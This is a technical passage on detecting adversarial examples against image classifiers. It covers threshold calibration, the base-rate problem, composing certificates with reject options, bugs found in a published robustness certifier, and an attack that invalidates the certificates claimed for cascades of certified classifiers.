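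Suppose that a pipeline receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector has a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 85%. It rejects 850 attacks, and also 5% of the 999,000 clean inputs, which is 49,950. Only one rejection in 60 is an attack. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, then

P(attack | rejected) = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

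Raising the true positive rate hardly helps. Catching every attack would add only 150 to the 850 already caught, and rejected clean inputs would still outnumber rejected attacks by about 50 to one. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 4% would reject 9,990 fewer clean inputs. For half of the rejections to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% while the detector still caught 850 attacks.

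Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. The argument applies equally to adversarial examples. Wan and Yang aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1% and measured 0.027%, which would mean rejecting about 270 clean inputs in this example. Most of the detectors described so far were tested at false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, so an operator who expects few attacks can't learn much from their published true positive rates.

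### Setting the threshold

To get a chosen false positive rate α, the developer scores n clean inputs that played no part in building the detector, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. The detector then rejects any input that scores above the threshold. With 100 clean inputs and α = 5%, k is 96, so four of the 100 scores lie above the threshold.

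Yun and colleagues prove that this works using ranks. If a new clean input comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The detector rejects the input only if its score is among the top five, which has probability 5/101, or 4.95%. The proof holds for any score distribution, and ties can only lower the rate. It requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. It also requires at least 19 clean calibration inputs for a rate of 5%, and 999 for a rate of 0.1%. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never rejects anything.

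A simpler method sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the clean scores. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this with α = 2% and says it ensures that the detector flags at most 2% of clean samples. That holds for the samples used to set the threshold, but only approximately for new ones. With 100 clean inputs and α = 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score, and the expected share of new clean inputs flagged would be 6/101, or 5.9%. The gap between this share and α disappears as the number of inputs used to set the threshold grows.

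A more serious limitation of the rank argument is that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The one set the developer has may give a higher rate. For a continuous score, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the false positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Its spread relative to α is roughly 1/√(nα). Keeping the rate within about a tenth of its target therefore takes around 2,000 clean inputs for a target of 5%, and around 100,000 for 0.1%.

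Yun and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 calibration sets at each of several sizes, with a target of 5%. The last column gives the spread the Beta distribution predicts.

| Clean inputs used | Average false positive rate | Worst 5% of sets: at least | Standard deviation | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 8.32% | 2.00 points | 2.15 points |
| 500 | 5.50% | 7.12% | 0.89 points | 0.97 points |
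| 1,000 | 5.31% | 6.20% | 0.59 points | 0.69 points |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 5.76% | 0.25 points | 0.44 points |

The larger sets varied less than predicted, probably because they overlapped heavily, since they all came from the same 5,000 images. With all 5,000, the detector rejected 279 of 5,000 other test images, or 5.58%. At this size, the threshold and the final count each have a random error of about 0.3 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a result 0.58 points above 5%.

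Wan and Yang use a stricter rule, named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, which limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set. The developer picks a tolerance δ, and the rule chooses the smallest k for which

P(at least k of n clean scores fall below the true 1 − α quantile) ≤ δ.

The false positive rate then exceeds α with probability at most δ. For 100 inputs, with α and δ both at 5%, k rises from 96 to 99. The average false positive rate drops to about 2%, but the detector also catches somewhat fewer adversarial examples.

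Both rules can be applied to systems with several stages. If the system rejects an input only when both stages object, every rejection is also a rejection by the first stage, so a limit on the first stage's false positive rate also limits the system's. This holds however strongly the stages depend on each other, and Wan and Yang rely on it. If either stage can reject an input alone, the system's false positive rate is at most the sum of the stages' rates, so two stages set to 2.5% each stay within 5% on average. Those settings may be stricter than necessary when the stages wrongly reject some of the same inputs. The alternative is to combine the scores into one and calibrate that, as Yun and colleagues do with their detector's two scores.

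### How calibration goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to set the detector's threshold on the data used to train it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a detector measured how far an image's activations lay from those typical of its class, using a separate estimate of the normal variation for each class. With its threshold set to give 5% false positives on its training data, it flagged every attacked image, even when the attacker was trying to evade a closely related detector. It also rejected 77% of new clean images, although it had appeared to be the only robust detector in the study.

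A detector like this has adapted to its training images, so they score as unusually normal, and a threshold set on them comes out far too low. When Borji set the thresholds on separate clean images, all the detectors had false positive rates of 4% to 5%, and this detector caught none of the evasive attacks. Borji's attacks are unusual because they make large, visible changes to an image without changing the classifier's label. But the calibration error involves only clean images, so it could affect a detector for any kind of attack.

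A threshold can also become wrong after deployment, when the clean inputs change. Yun and colleagues kept their 5% threshold and altered the test images in ways unrelated to an attack. The false positive rate stayed between 4.7% and 6.5% for changes in brightness, changes in contrast and blurring, but rose to 35.0% for random noise and 78.8% for pixelation. Resetting the threshold on images with the same alteration brought all five rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

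The developer therefore has to know which changes to expect. In a related experiment, Yun and colleagues used a score that compares each image with its unaltered original, which a deployed detector couldn't do. When they calibrated it only on images with added noise, it rejected 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. When they calibrated it on a mixture of noisy, cropped and mirrored images, the rates were between 4.3% and 5.6%.

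Recalibration lowers the false positive rate by raising the threshold, which can let many more attacks through. Yun and colleagues did not report how many more, but Wan and Yang found a large increase when they compared older detectors. Wan and Yang set thresholds on ordinary photographs, aiming for 0.5% false positives, and then tested the detectors on satellite images. One detector, based on the geometry of a network's activations, rejected 57% of the clean satellite images and caught 84% of the attacks. After recalibration on satellite images, it rejected 0.2% of the clean ones and caught 29% of the attacks. Much of its earlier detection rate had come from rejecting satellite images in general. Wan and Yang's own detector caught every attack with both thresholds and rejected no clean satellite images, though the test included only 2,000 of them.

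Developers cannot infer the true positive rate from a threshold, even a perfectly calibrated one. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so they are not exchangeable with any data the developer has collected.

### Choosing an operating point

Calibration tells the developer how to reach a false positive rate, but not which rate to aim for. Yun and colleagues combine the two system accuracies into one figure. If a share p of inputs are attacks, then

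overall accuracy = (1 − p)·CA + p·RA,

where CA is system clean accuracy and RA is system robust accuracy. The developer rarely knows p, so they prove that overall accuracy is at least CA × RA whatever p is, and suggest choosing the threshold that makes this product largest.

The product of CA and RA is a correct lower bound on overall accuracy, but it is looser than it needs to be. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of CA and RA, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Since neither is above 1, that smaller value is at least as large as the product. No higher bound holds for every proportion of attacks, because overall accuracy equals CA when there are no attacks and RA when every input is an attack.

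The two bounds can lead to different choices. These are the results of Yun and colleagues for the one-step attack, from a separate set of measurements that differs slightly from the one used earlier:

| False positive rate | CA | RA | CA × RA | Smaller of the two | Overall, 1% attacks | Overall, 50% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 71.4% | 91.6% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
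| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 82.3% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 90.9% |
| 15% | 80.3% | 98.6% | 79.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 89.5% |

The product is largest at a false positive rate of 10%, but the guaranteed minimum is largest at 5%, so a developer who chose the rate with the largest product would give up almost four percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. Of the rates in the table, 10% gives the best overall accuracy only if attacks make up between about 41% and 76% of all inputs, which is unlikely for most systems. If attacks make up less than about 14% of inputs, a false positive rate of 1% is best.

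Yun and colleagues also give a bound for a developer who knows that p is at most some value p′. With p′ = 1%, a developer using this bound would choose a false positive rate of 1%, which agrees with the table. The exact minimum is the smaller of CA and (1 − p′)·CA + p′·RA. At a 1% false positive rate, this is 91.6%, compared with 85.7% from their bound.

All of these rules depend on the attack used to measure RA. Against PGD, the same detector had a system robust accuracy of 99.3% at a 5% false positive rate, so there would be no reason to accept a higher false positive rate. An attack designed to evade the detector would lower RA at every threshold and could change which threshold is best.

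Overall accuracy also treats a needless rejection and an accepted error as equally bad. They seldom are, and Yin and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by optimising a utility function that reflects how bad each one actually is. Suppose that one million inputs include 1,000 one-step attacks, and that the developer raises the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. Based on the figures above, the pipeline then rejects about 32,400 more clean inputs that it would have labelled correctly, and accepts about 200 fewer misclassified attacks. If we count only the accepted errors that come from attacks, the change is worthwhile when an accepted error is at least 160 times as bad as a needless rejection.

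The stricter threshold also rejects about 7,600 more clean inputs that the classifier would have mislabelled. If those mistakes do as much harm as the ones caused by attacks, the stricter threshold is worthwhile when an accepted error does only about four times as much harm as a needless rejection. With attacks this rare, nearly all of the detector's benefit would come from catching the classifier's mistakes on clean inputs.

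## Which guarantees of the parts hold for the whole

Calibration controls what a pipeline does with unaltered inputs, but every figure given so far for attacked inputs depends on the attack used. A certificate holds against all attacks within the budget. Most certificates cover a classifier or a detector alone, so a developer who joins the two has to work out which certificates still apply to the pipeline.

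B(x, ε) is the ball of all inputs within distance ε of x, and y is the true label of x. As before, S(x′) is ⊥ if D(x′) = 1, and C(x′) otherwise.

### No wrong label within the budget

If C gives the right label y everywhere in B(x, ε), the pipeline never outputs a wrong label there, because S(x′) is either ⊥ or y for every x′ in the ball.

The proof assumes only that D either keeps the classifier's label or replaces it with ⊥. Even a detector that was badly trained, random or written by the attacker couldn't turn a right label into a wrong one. A routing cascade can replace the label with a second model's, which may be wrong, so the first model's certificate doesn't cover the cascade.

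### The right label within the budget

Without a detector, the same certificate also guarantees the right label for every input in the ball. With a detector, it no longer guarantees this, because D may reject some x′ in the ball. The attacker can then submit x′ and get ⊥, even though C(x′) = y.

To restore the guarantee, the developer also needs a certificate that D accepts everything in the ball. If C gives the right label within ε_C of x and D accepts everything within ε_D, the pipeline returns the right label within the smaller of the two distances.

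Checking that D accepts x does not guarantee that it accepts inputs close to x. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) tested the confidence-calibrated training of Stutz and colleagues on handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.4. The classifier rejected 1.82% of the unaltered digits, but for 99.30% of the digits it rejected some altered version within 0.02, a twentieth of the budget. So at most 0.7% of the digits could have a certificate of acceptance at that distance.

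### Robust accuracy with detection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter measure than system robust accuracy. The pipeline is robust on x if S(x) = y and if S(x′) is y or ⊥ for every x′ in B(x, ε). The share of inputs that pass is the robust accuracy with detection. A pipeline that rejects everything scores zero, because it has to label the unaltered input correctly. The failure rate on this measure has a simple limit:

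robust error with detection ≤ robust error of C + false positive rate.

To prove it, take an input x on which the pipeline fails. If D rejects x, then x counts towards the false positive rate. If D accepts x, then C must mislabel either x or some x′ in the ball, so x counts towards the robust error of C. Every failure counts towards at least one of the two rates, so the share of failures is at most their sum.

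A classifier with 70% robust accuracy and a detector with a 5% false positive rate therefore guarantee only 65%, less than the classifier alone. This worst case happens if C would have robustly handled every unaltered input that D rejects, and if the attacker can find an error that D accepts for each of the other 30%. System robust accuracy, by contrast, cannot fall below the classifier's robust accuracy.

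Splitting the inputs according to whether C is robust on them gives an exact formula:

robust accuracy with detection = robust accuracy of C − lost + rescued.

The lost inputs are those that C handles robustly but D rejects when unaltered. The rescued inputs are those that the pipeline labels correctly when unaltered and that an attack could make C mislabel, but for which D rejects every mislabelled version in the ball. This last condition is hard to meet because the ball can contain so many pictures. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, so the ball contains up to 17^3072 pictures, or about 10^3780.

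The 65% is only as reliable as the 70% it depends on, and a figure measured by running attacks is only an upper bound. For a guarantee, the developer needs what *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls certified robust accuracy, the share of test samples that the model labels correctly and for which ε is a certificate.

### Detection rates measured on known attacks

A detector's true positive rate on attacks that target only the classifier guarantees nothing about other attacks. A detector that memorised the attacked images in the test set and rejected only those would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, but an attacker could get past it by changing one more pixel.

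Real detectors generalise better than this, but the same logical gap remains because the test covers only one altered image per ball, and the attacker can choose any image in that ball.

Even a long search can miss an adversarial example. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points on a picture of an eight, and the network still correctly labelled the worst image they found. An exhaustive search then found a version within the same perturbation budget that the network labelled as a two.

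A low measured true positive rate can still show that a detector is bad, because every attacked input that the pipeline accepts and mislabels is a definite failure. A high rate can't show that the detector is good. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) argued that detectors need proofs because adaptive attacks had broken most of the earlier ones.

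### Guarantees with a failure probability

Some certificates hold only with high probability. A smoothed classifier, for example, labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. Its certified distance depends on how dominant that label is, which the system estimates from a sample, so the certificate is valid only with a chosen confidence 1 − α. If the sample doesn't support a label at that confidence, the classifier abstains. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports these abstentions separately, since leaving them out would overstate the guarantee.

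If the classifier's guarantee fails with probability at most α and the detector's with probability at most β, then the probability that at least one fails is at most α + β. This bound holds however the two failures are related.

Suppose a random test sample gives 99% confidence that the classifier's robust accuracy is at least 70%. The calibration rule that Wan and Yang use can keep the false positive rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. The 65% bound for the pipeline then holds with at least 94% confidence.

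These probabilities describe different kinds of risk. The developer draws the calibration set once, so an unlucky draw affects the pipeline for as long as the resulting threshold is in use. A smoothed classifier draws new noise for each input. If each certificate fails with probability at most 0.1%, up to 1,000 certificates in a million will be wrong on average. An attacker who can submit the same input 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

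### Stages that alter the input

Some pipelines apply a transformation T to the image before classifying it, as MagNet does with its reformer. The pipeline then outputs C(T(x′)), but the certificate covers C(x′), so it no longer applies.

An example with single numbers as inputs shows how this can fail. Let C label positive numbers "cat" and negative numbers "dog". If the input is 1.0 and the budget is 0.5, C outputs "cat" for everything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the certificate is valid. Let T replace each input with the nearer of two typical values, −1 and 2.2. T moves the unaltered input to 2.2, which C still labels "cat". But if an attacker lowers the input to 0.55, T moves it to −1 and the pipeline outputs "dog".

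A proof of the guarantee must also cover T. One way is to bound how much T can magnify a change in its input. L is a Lipschitz bound for T if moving the input by a distance d never moves T's output by more than L·d. With such a bound, T maps every x′ in B(x, ε) to a point within L·ε of T(x), so it is enough to certify C within that distance of T(x). The T in the example has no such bound, because its output jumps at 0.6.

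Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certify whole networks by computing a Lipschitz bound for each layer and multiplying the bounds. The certificate is valid for a distance ε if the highest score leads every other score by more than ε times the bound for that pair of scores. If the lead is 3 and the bound is 10, the certificate covers any distance below 0.3. Adding a repair stage with a bound of 2 doubles the total bound to 20, so the same lead covers only distances below 0.15.

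None of this is necessary if only the detector uses the altered copy, as in feature squeezing. The label still comes from C(x′), so the pipeline can't output a wrong label within the certified distance.

### Rejecting whatever can't be certified

A certified classifier can also do the detector's job by accepting x′ only if there is a proof that C is constant on B(x′, ε), and outputting ⊥ otherwise. This check doesn't require the original input or any information about whether anyone altered x′.

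Suppose the pipeline accepts x′, an altered version of x at a distance of at most ε. Then x lies in B(x′, ε), because distance is symmetric. C is constant on that ball, so C(x′) = C(x), and the accepted label is the one C gives the unaltered input.

The attacker can still force a rejection, but can't cause a new mistake. But if C already mislabels x, the attacker may be able to find a version of x that the pipeline accepts with the same wrong label.

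The rule protects an input up to distance 2ε if the pipeline accepts it unaltered, and up to ε otherwise. Suppose the pipeline accepts an unaltered input x and also some x′ within 2ε of x. The point halfway between them is within ε of both, so it lies in both certified balls, and C must give x and x′ the same label. Tramèr proves a version with half the radius, as part of a wider equivalence between detecting and classifying attacks, and notes that the idea is implicit in earlier work by Wong and Kolter.

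The cost is that the pipeline rejects every unaltered input that it can't certify, so its system clean accuracy equals its certified robust accuracy. Tobler and colleagues report the figures needed to work this out for two networks, using L2 budgets:

| Share of unaltered images | Handwritten digits, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.141 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier correct | 98.4% | 57.7% |
| Accepted | 95.7% | 46.1% |
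| Accepted and correct | 95.4% | 36.0% |
| Accepted and wrong | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Correct but rejected | 3.0% | 21.8% |

The drawback of rejection is small on digits, but on CIFAR-10 the pipeline would reject more than half of the unaltered images, including over a third of those that the classifier gets right. In return, rejection improves the worst case. The certificates cannot rule out that an attacker could cause errors on 64% of the CIFAR-10 images without rejection, whereas with it, accepted errors are possible only on the 42% that the classifier mislabels even when they are unaltered.

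Some of these rejections are unnecessary, because a certification method can fail to find a proof even when no allowed change would alter the label. A better method would accept more inputs without weakening the guarantee. However, *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness no matter which algorithm selects the inputs to reject.

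Laidlaw and Feizi apply the same rule with an attack-based check instead of a certified one, which allows a stronger classifier but gives no proof.

### Certifying the classifier and the reject option together

Rejecting on failed certification requires C to be constant over a whole ball. Sheikholeslami and colleagues ask for less. They give the network an extra reject class, a, and allow the output to switch between the true class and the reject class within the ball. If z_k is the network's score for class k, then for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every wrong class k,

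max(z_y(x′), z_a(x′)) > z_k(x′).

If this holds, no wrong class can have the highest score anywhere in the ball, so an accepted error is impossible.

Checking the condition point by point is infeasible, so they use interval bound propagation. This method tracks a range for every value in the network, starting from the input range x ± ε. Gowal and colleagues describe the steps:

1. For a layer that computes Wz + b, take the centre μ and half-width r of each range. The new centres are Wμ + b, and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
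2. For an activation function that never decreases, such as max(0, z), apply it to both ends of each range.
3. Repeat until the last layer, then check whether a wrong class could win.

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The ranges always contain the true values, but they may be much too wide because the method treats each value as if it could vary independently of the others.

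Take an image with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.2, and a budget of 0.1. The network has one hidden value, h = max(0, 5x₁ − 5x₂ − 1.5), and three scores:

- cat = 4h − 1
- dog = −0.5
- reject = 1 − 4h

For the unaltered image, h is 0.5, so the classifier chooses "cat" with a score of 1. The range of the value inside the max is centred at 0.5 with a half-width of 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1, so it runs from −0.5 to 1.5. After the max, h lies between 0 and 1.5.

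The joint certificate is valid even though neither "cat" nor "reject" beats "dog" everywhere. The average of their two scores is always 0, and the higher of two scores is never below their average, so one of them is always at least 0, which is above "dog". Checking each score separately fails because "cat" can fall to −1 and "reject" to −5, both below "dog". They can't both be that low at once, since one rises as the other falls.

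For each wrong class k, the general method likewise looks for a weight η between 0 and 1 such that η·z_y + (1 − η)·z_a stays above z_k over the whole range of the last hidden layer. Once η is fixed, this means checking a linear function, which is as easy as certifying a linear model.

Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about a network trained in the ordinary way, so the developer trains the network to tighten them. Gowal and colleagues start with a budget of zero and raise it slowly, because training is unstable otherwise. Sheikholeslami and colleagues combine three losses: the ordinary loss on unaltered images, the worst-case loss for the true label, and the worst-case value of the smaller of the losses for the true label and for rejecting. Interval bounds give upper limits on the two worst-case losses.

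A developer with a separate detector could use the same bounds to certify acceptance. If the upper bound on the detector's suspicion score over the whole ball is below the threshold, the detector accepts every input in the ball.

### Several reject classes

A single reject class may be too simple to cover all the attacked inputs around a class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with inputs on a line. A third of the inputs are real and cluster around 0, while the rest are attacks that cluster around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layer and one reject class can separate only one side, so it gets about 34% of inputs wrong. With two reject classes, it covers both sides and gets under 1% wrong.

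The certificate extends to several reject classes. At every point in the ball, the true class or at least one reject class must outscore each wrong class. The proof uses one weight for the true class and one for each reject class.

A developer could instead add a layer that merges the reject classes into one and gives the same outputs, but every extra layer loosens the interval bounds. In a small test on 400 points, the network with two reject classes had 14 points that it could verify only by rejecting and 13 that it could not verify at all. For the equivalent network with the extra layer, those numbers were 8 and 21.

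Adding reject classes does not always help, because several of them often end up catching the same attacks during training, a problem Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy. On CIFAR-10, a small network did best with four reject classes and did worse with ten than with one. They fixed this by adding a penalty when a reject class contributes too little to the proofs. With the penalty, performance was about the same with four to ten reject classes.

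### The certified error rates

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, using figures collected by Baharlouei and colleagues. The last row for each budget uses β-CROWN, a slower verification method that splits the proof into cases when it can't determine whether a hidden unit is on or off.

| L∞ budget | Method | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | No reject class | 50.51% | 68.44% |
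| 8/255 | One reject class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 8/255 | Several, β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| 16/255 | No reject class | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | One reject class | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| 16/255 | Several, β-CROWN | 66.25% | 62.81% |

At 8/255, adding one reject class lowered the certified error by 4.8 percentage points but raised the clean error by 5.1. At 16/255, it lowered the certified error by 10.2 points, and the clean error also fell slightly. The reject class seems most useful when the budget is large and the classifier can't keep its label constant over the whole ball.

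In the last two rows, the certified error is lower than the clean error. This would be impossible if both counted the same failures, because the ball includes the unaltered image. The clean error must count the rejection of a clean image as a mistake, while the certified error counts it as safe. In the last row, at least 3.4% of clean images must be rejected. The certified figures are therefore upper limits only on misclassified inputs that the detector accepts. On Tramèr's stricter measure, the error in that row can't be below 66.25%.

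The 57.55% figure also needs some caution. No attack should succeed more often than the certified error allows, but elsewhere in the paper Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.29% of images against a network with nearly the same clean error. The two results may come from different networks or from different ways of counting rejections.

Even if the reported results are right, these networks label fewer than half of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Most developers would probably still prefer the best adversarially trained classifier, which has no proof but is far more accurate.

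### When the certifier is wrong

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that issues it. Tobler and colleagues examined a published certifier by Leino and colleagues that adds a ⊥ score to a network's outputs. If j is the class with the highest score, the ⊥ score should be the largest value of

z_i + ε·L_ij

over all the other classes i, where L_ij is the Lipschitz bound for the pair. This is how high a rival could effectively climb within the budget. If it exceeds z_j, then ⊥ wins and the system doesn't certify the output.

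The program has to leave class j out of this comparison, which it did by setting class j's entry to minus infinity. But it did the same to every other class whose score equaled z_j. When all the scores were tied, nothing was left to compare, so the ⊥ score was minus infinity and the program certified the output for any ε. An input with tied scores lies on a decision boundary, where the smallest change can alter the label, so it should never receive a certificate.

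An attacker can produce such ties. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to look for inputs that made every score zero, and found them for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They searched among all possible inputs, so this doesn't show that an attacker could produce a tie by slightly changing a given photograph. But the same bug can matter when only the top two scores are tied, because the program then ignores the closest competing class. The joint condition for reject classes has a similar weakness. Baharlouei and colleagues write it with ≥ instead of >, so a tie passes the check and the output depends on how the program breaks ties.

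The other bugs were in the calculation of the Lipschitz bounds. One made the bounds far too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were correctly labelled and robust at an L2 distance of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the digits it had certified. Someone could publish such a model and have it pass as highly robust. Separately, rounding errors made the program compute bounds of zero for networks with extremely small weights.

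Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a program against its specification. The replacement uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but this computation is needed only once for each network. The share of images the replacement certified was only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points lower than the original program's estimate.

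The remaining gap is that the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its calculations. Its label could therefore differ from the certified one when two scores are very close. Unless the certificate accounts for rounding, it does not strictly apply to the deployed classifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem.

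## Sending inputs to a second model instead of rejecting them

Rejecting a harmless input leaves the user without a label. A routing cascade passes flagged inputs to another model instead. In the simplest version, an adversarially trained classifier R labels the flagged inputs, and a standard classifier N, which is more accurate on ordinary inputs, labels the rest:

S(x) = R(x) if D(x) = 1, and S(x) = N(x) otherwise.

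Suppose that N labels 98% of unaltered inputs correctly, R labels 93%, and the detector flags 5%. If the flags are unrelated to the classifiers' mistakes, the cascade labels 97.75% of unaltered inputs correctly. If a pipeline instead rejects flagged inputs and uses R for the rest, it labels only 88.35% correctly.

### The weaker model behind the detector

The cascade's advantage disappears under attack. Suppose R labels 75% of attacked inputs correctly, N labels none correctly, and the detector flags 90%. The cascade then gets about 67.5% right, compared with 75% if R handled every input.

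An attacker who knows about the detector, D, can do more damage. They only need to find one altered input, within the budget, that D accepts and N mislabels. N mislabels some nearby version of almost every input, so D is the only real obstacle. If the attacker can always evade D, the cascade's accuracy falls to zero. If the pipeline rejected flagged inputs instead, the same attacker would still have to fool R, which would label 75% of the inputs correctly.

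Even if R has a certificate, the developer would also have to prove that the detector sends every input in the ball to R.

### Cascades of certified classifiers

Certificates can also decide which model answers, without a separate detector. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, built a cascade of this kind because training for certified robustness had left many of their networks' weights at zero, wasting much of their capacity. They trained several networks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade labels a new image as follows:

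1. The first network computes a label and tries to prove that no change within the budget would alter it.
2. If the proof succeeds, the cascade outputs that label as certified.
3. If it fails, the next network tries.
4. If every network fails, the cascade outputs "no certificate".

Wong and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, cascading lowered a residual network's certified error from 46.1% to 36.4% but raised its error on unaltered images from 31.7% to 35.9%.

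The certified figure turned out to be invalid. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade can issue false certificates even when every network in it has a sound certifier, meaning one that issues only true certificates.

Two networks that label single numbers can show this. Let the perturbation budget be 1. The first network labels numbers below 0 "dog" and the rest "cat". The second labels numbers below −2 "dog" and the rest "cat". Each network certifies its label if the input is more than 1 away from its boundary, so both are sound.

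| Input | First network | Second network | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | dog, not certified | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| −1.2 | dog, certified | cat, not certified | dog, certified |

The two inputs are only 0.6 apart, but the cascade certifies a different label for each. Both certificates are valid for the networks that produced them but not for the cascade. The second network's proof covers only its own label, while the cascade's output also depends on whether the first network's label can be certified, and a perturbation within the budget can change that.

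If the input at −0.6 is really a cat, an attacker can move it to −1.2, where the first network certifies the wrong label. If the input at −1.2 is really a dog, the attacker can move it to −0.6, where the first network can no longer certify a label and the second network certifies the wrong one.

### The cascade attack

Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack called CasA:

1. Record the cascade's label for the unaltered image.
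2. List the networks that give the image a different label. The others can be skipped, because a sound network that gives the cascade's label here can't certify another label within the budget. Always include the last network, because this version of the cascade uses its label when no network finds a proof.
3. For each listed network, use PGD to look for a change that makes it certify its label while all the earlier networks fail to certify theirs. For the last network, a different label is enough, certified or not.
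4. Stop when the cascade's label changes.

Running the certifiers at every step is slow, so the attack normally uses the networks' scores instead. It raises the target network's score for its own label and pushes the earlier networks towards giving every class the same probability. On one set of digit networks, this cut the time for 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06, but the attack was slightly less effective, leaving the cascade with 7.7% accuracy instead of 4.9%.

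Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 of the cascades that Wong and colleagues had published. These are six of the results:

| Images and budget | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Correct certified labels broken | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L∞ 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Digits, L∞ 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
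| Digits, L2 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

The first row gives the paper's headline result, an accuracy of 11% instead of the claimed 97% (96.3% in the detailed results). The attack broke the certificates of about 85% of the test digits. The first network alone correctly certifies 95.5% of the test digits, so nearly all the broken certificates were for digits that it labels correctly and robustly by itself. Adding more networks made the system far less robust. The later networks were trained only on the few digits left over, and they probably mislabel many ordinary ones.

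The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues say that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always" below the certified accuracy of its best single network, but this is true of only seven of the 15 cascades in their results, and all seven are on digits. The other eight may still be less robust than they look, since a stronger attack could lower their accuracy further.

The original cascade, by Wong and colleagues, outputs "no certificate" when every proof fails, so some of the attack's successes would only be rejections there. The attack also was not run on the cascade with the 36.4% certified error, because the published files contained only one of its networks. The theorem still means that 36.4% isn't a valid upper bound on that cascade's error.

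### Why rejecting removes the fault

If the cascade rejects an input (outputs ⊥) whenever the first network fails to find a proof, an attacker can't cause a new mistake. In the example, −1.2 still gets "dog", but −0.6 gets ⊥.

If −1.2 is really a dog, the attacker can now only force a rejection. If −0.6 is really a cat, the attacker can still move it to −1.2 and get "dog", but the first network already makes that mistake on the unaltered input. However, the system loses every label the later networks would have supplied.

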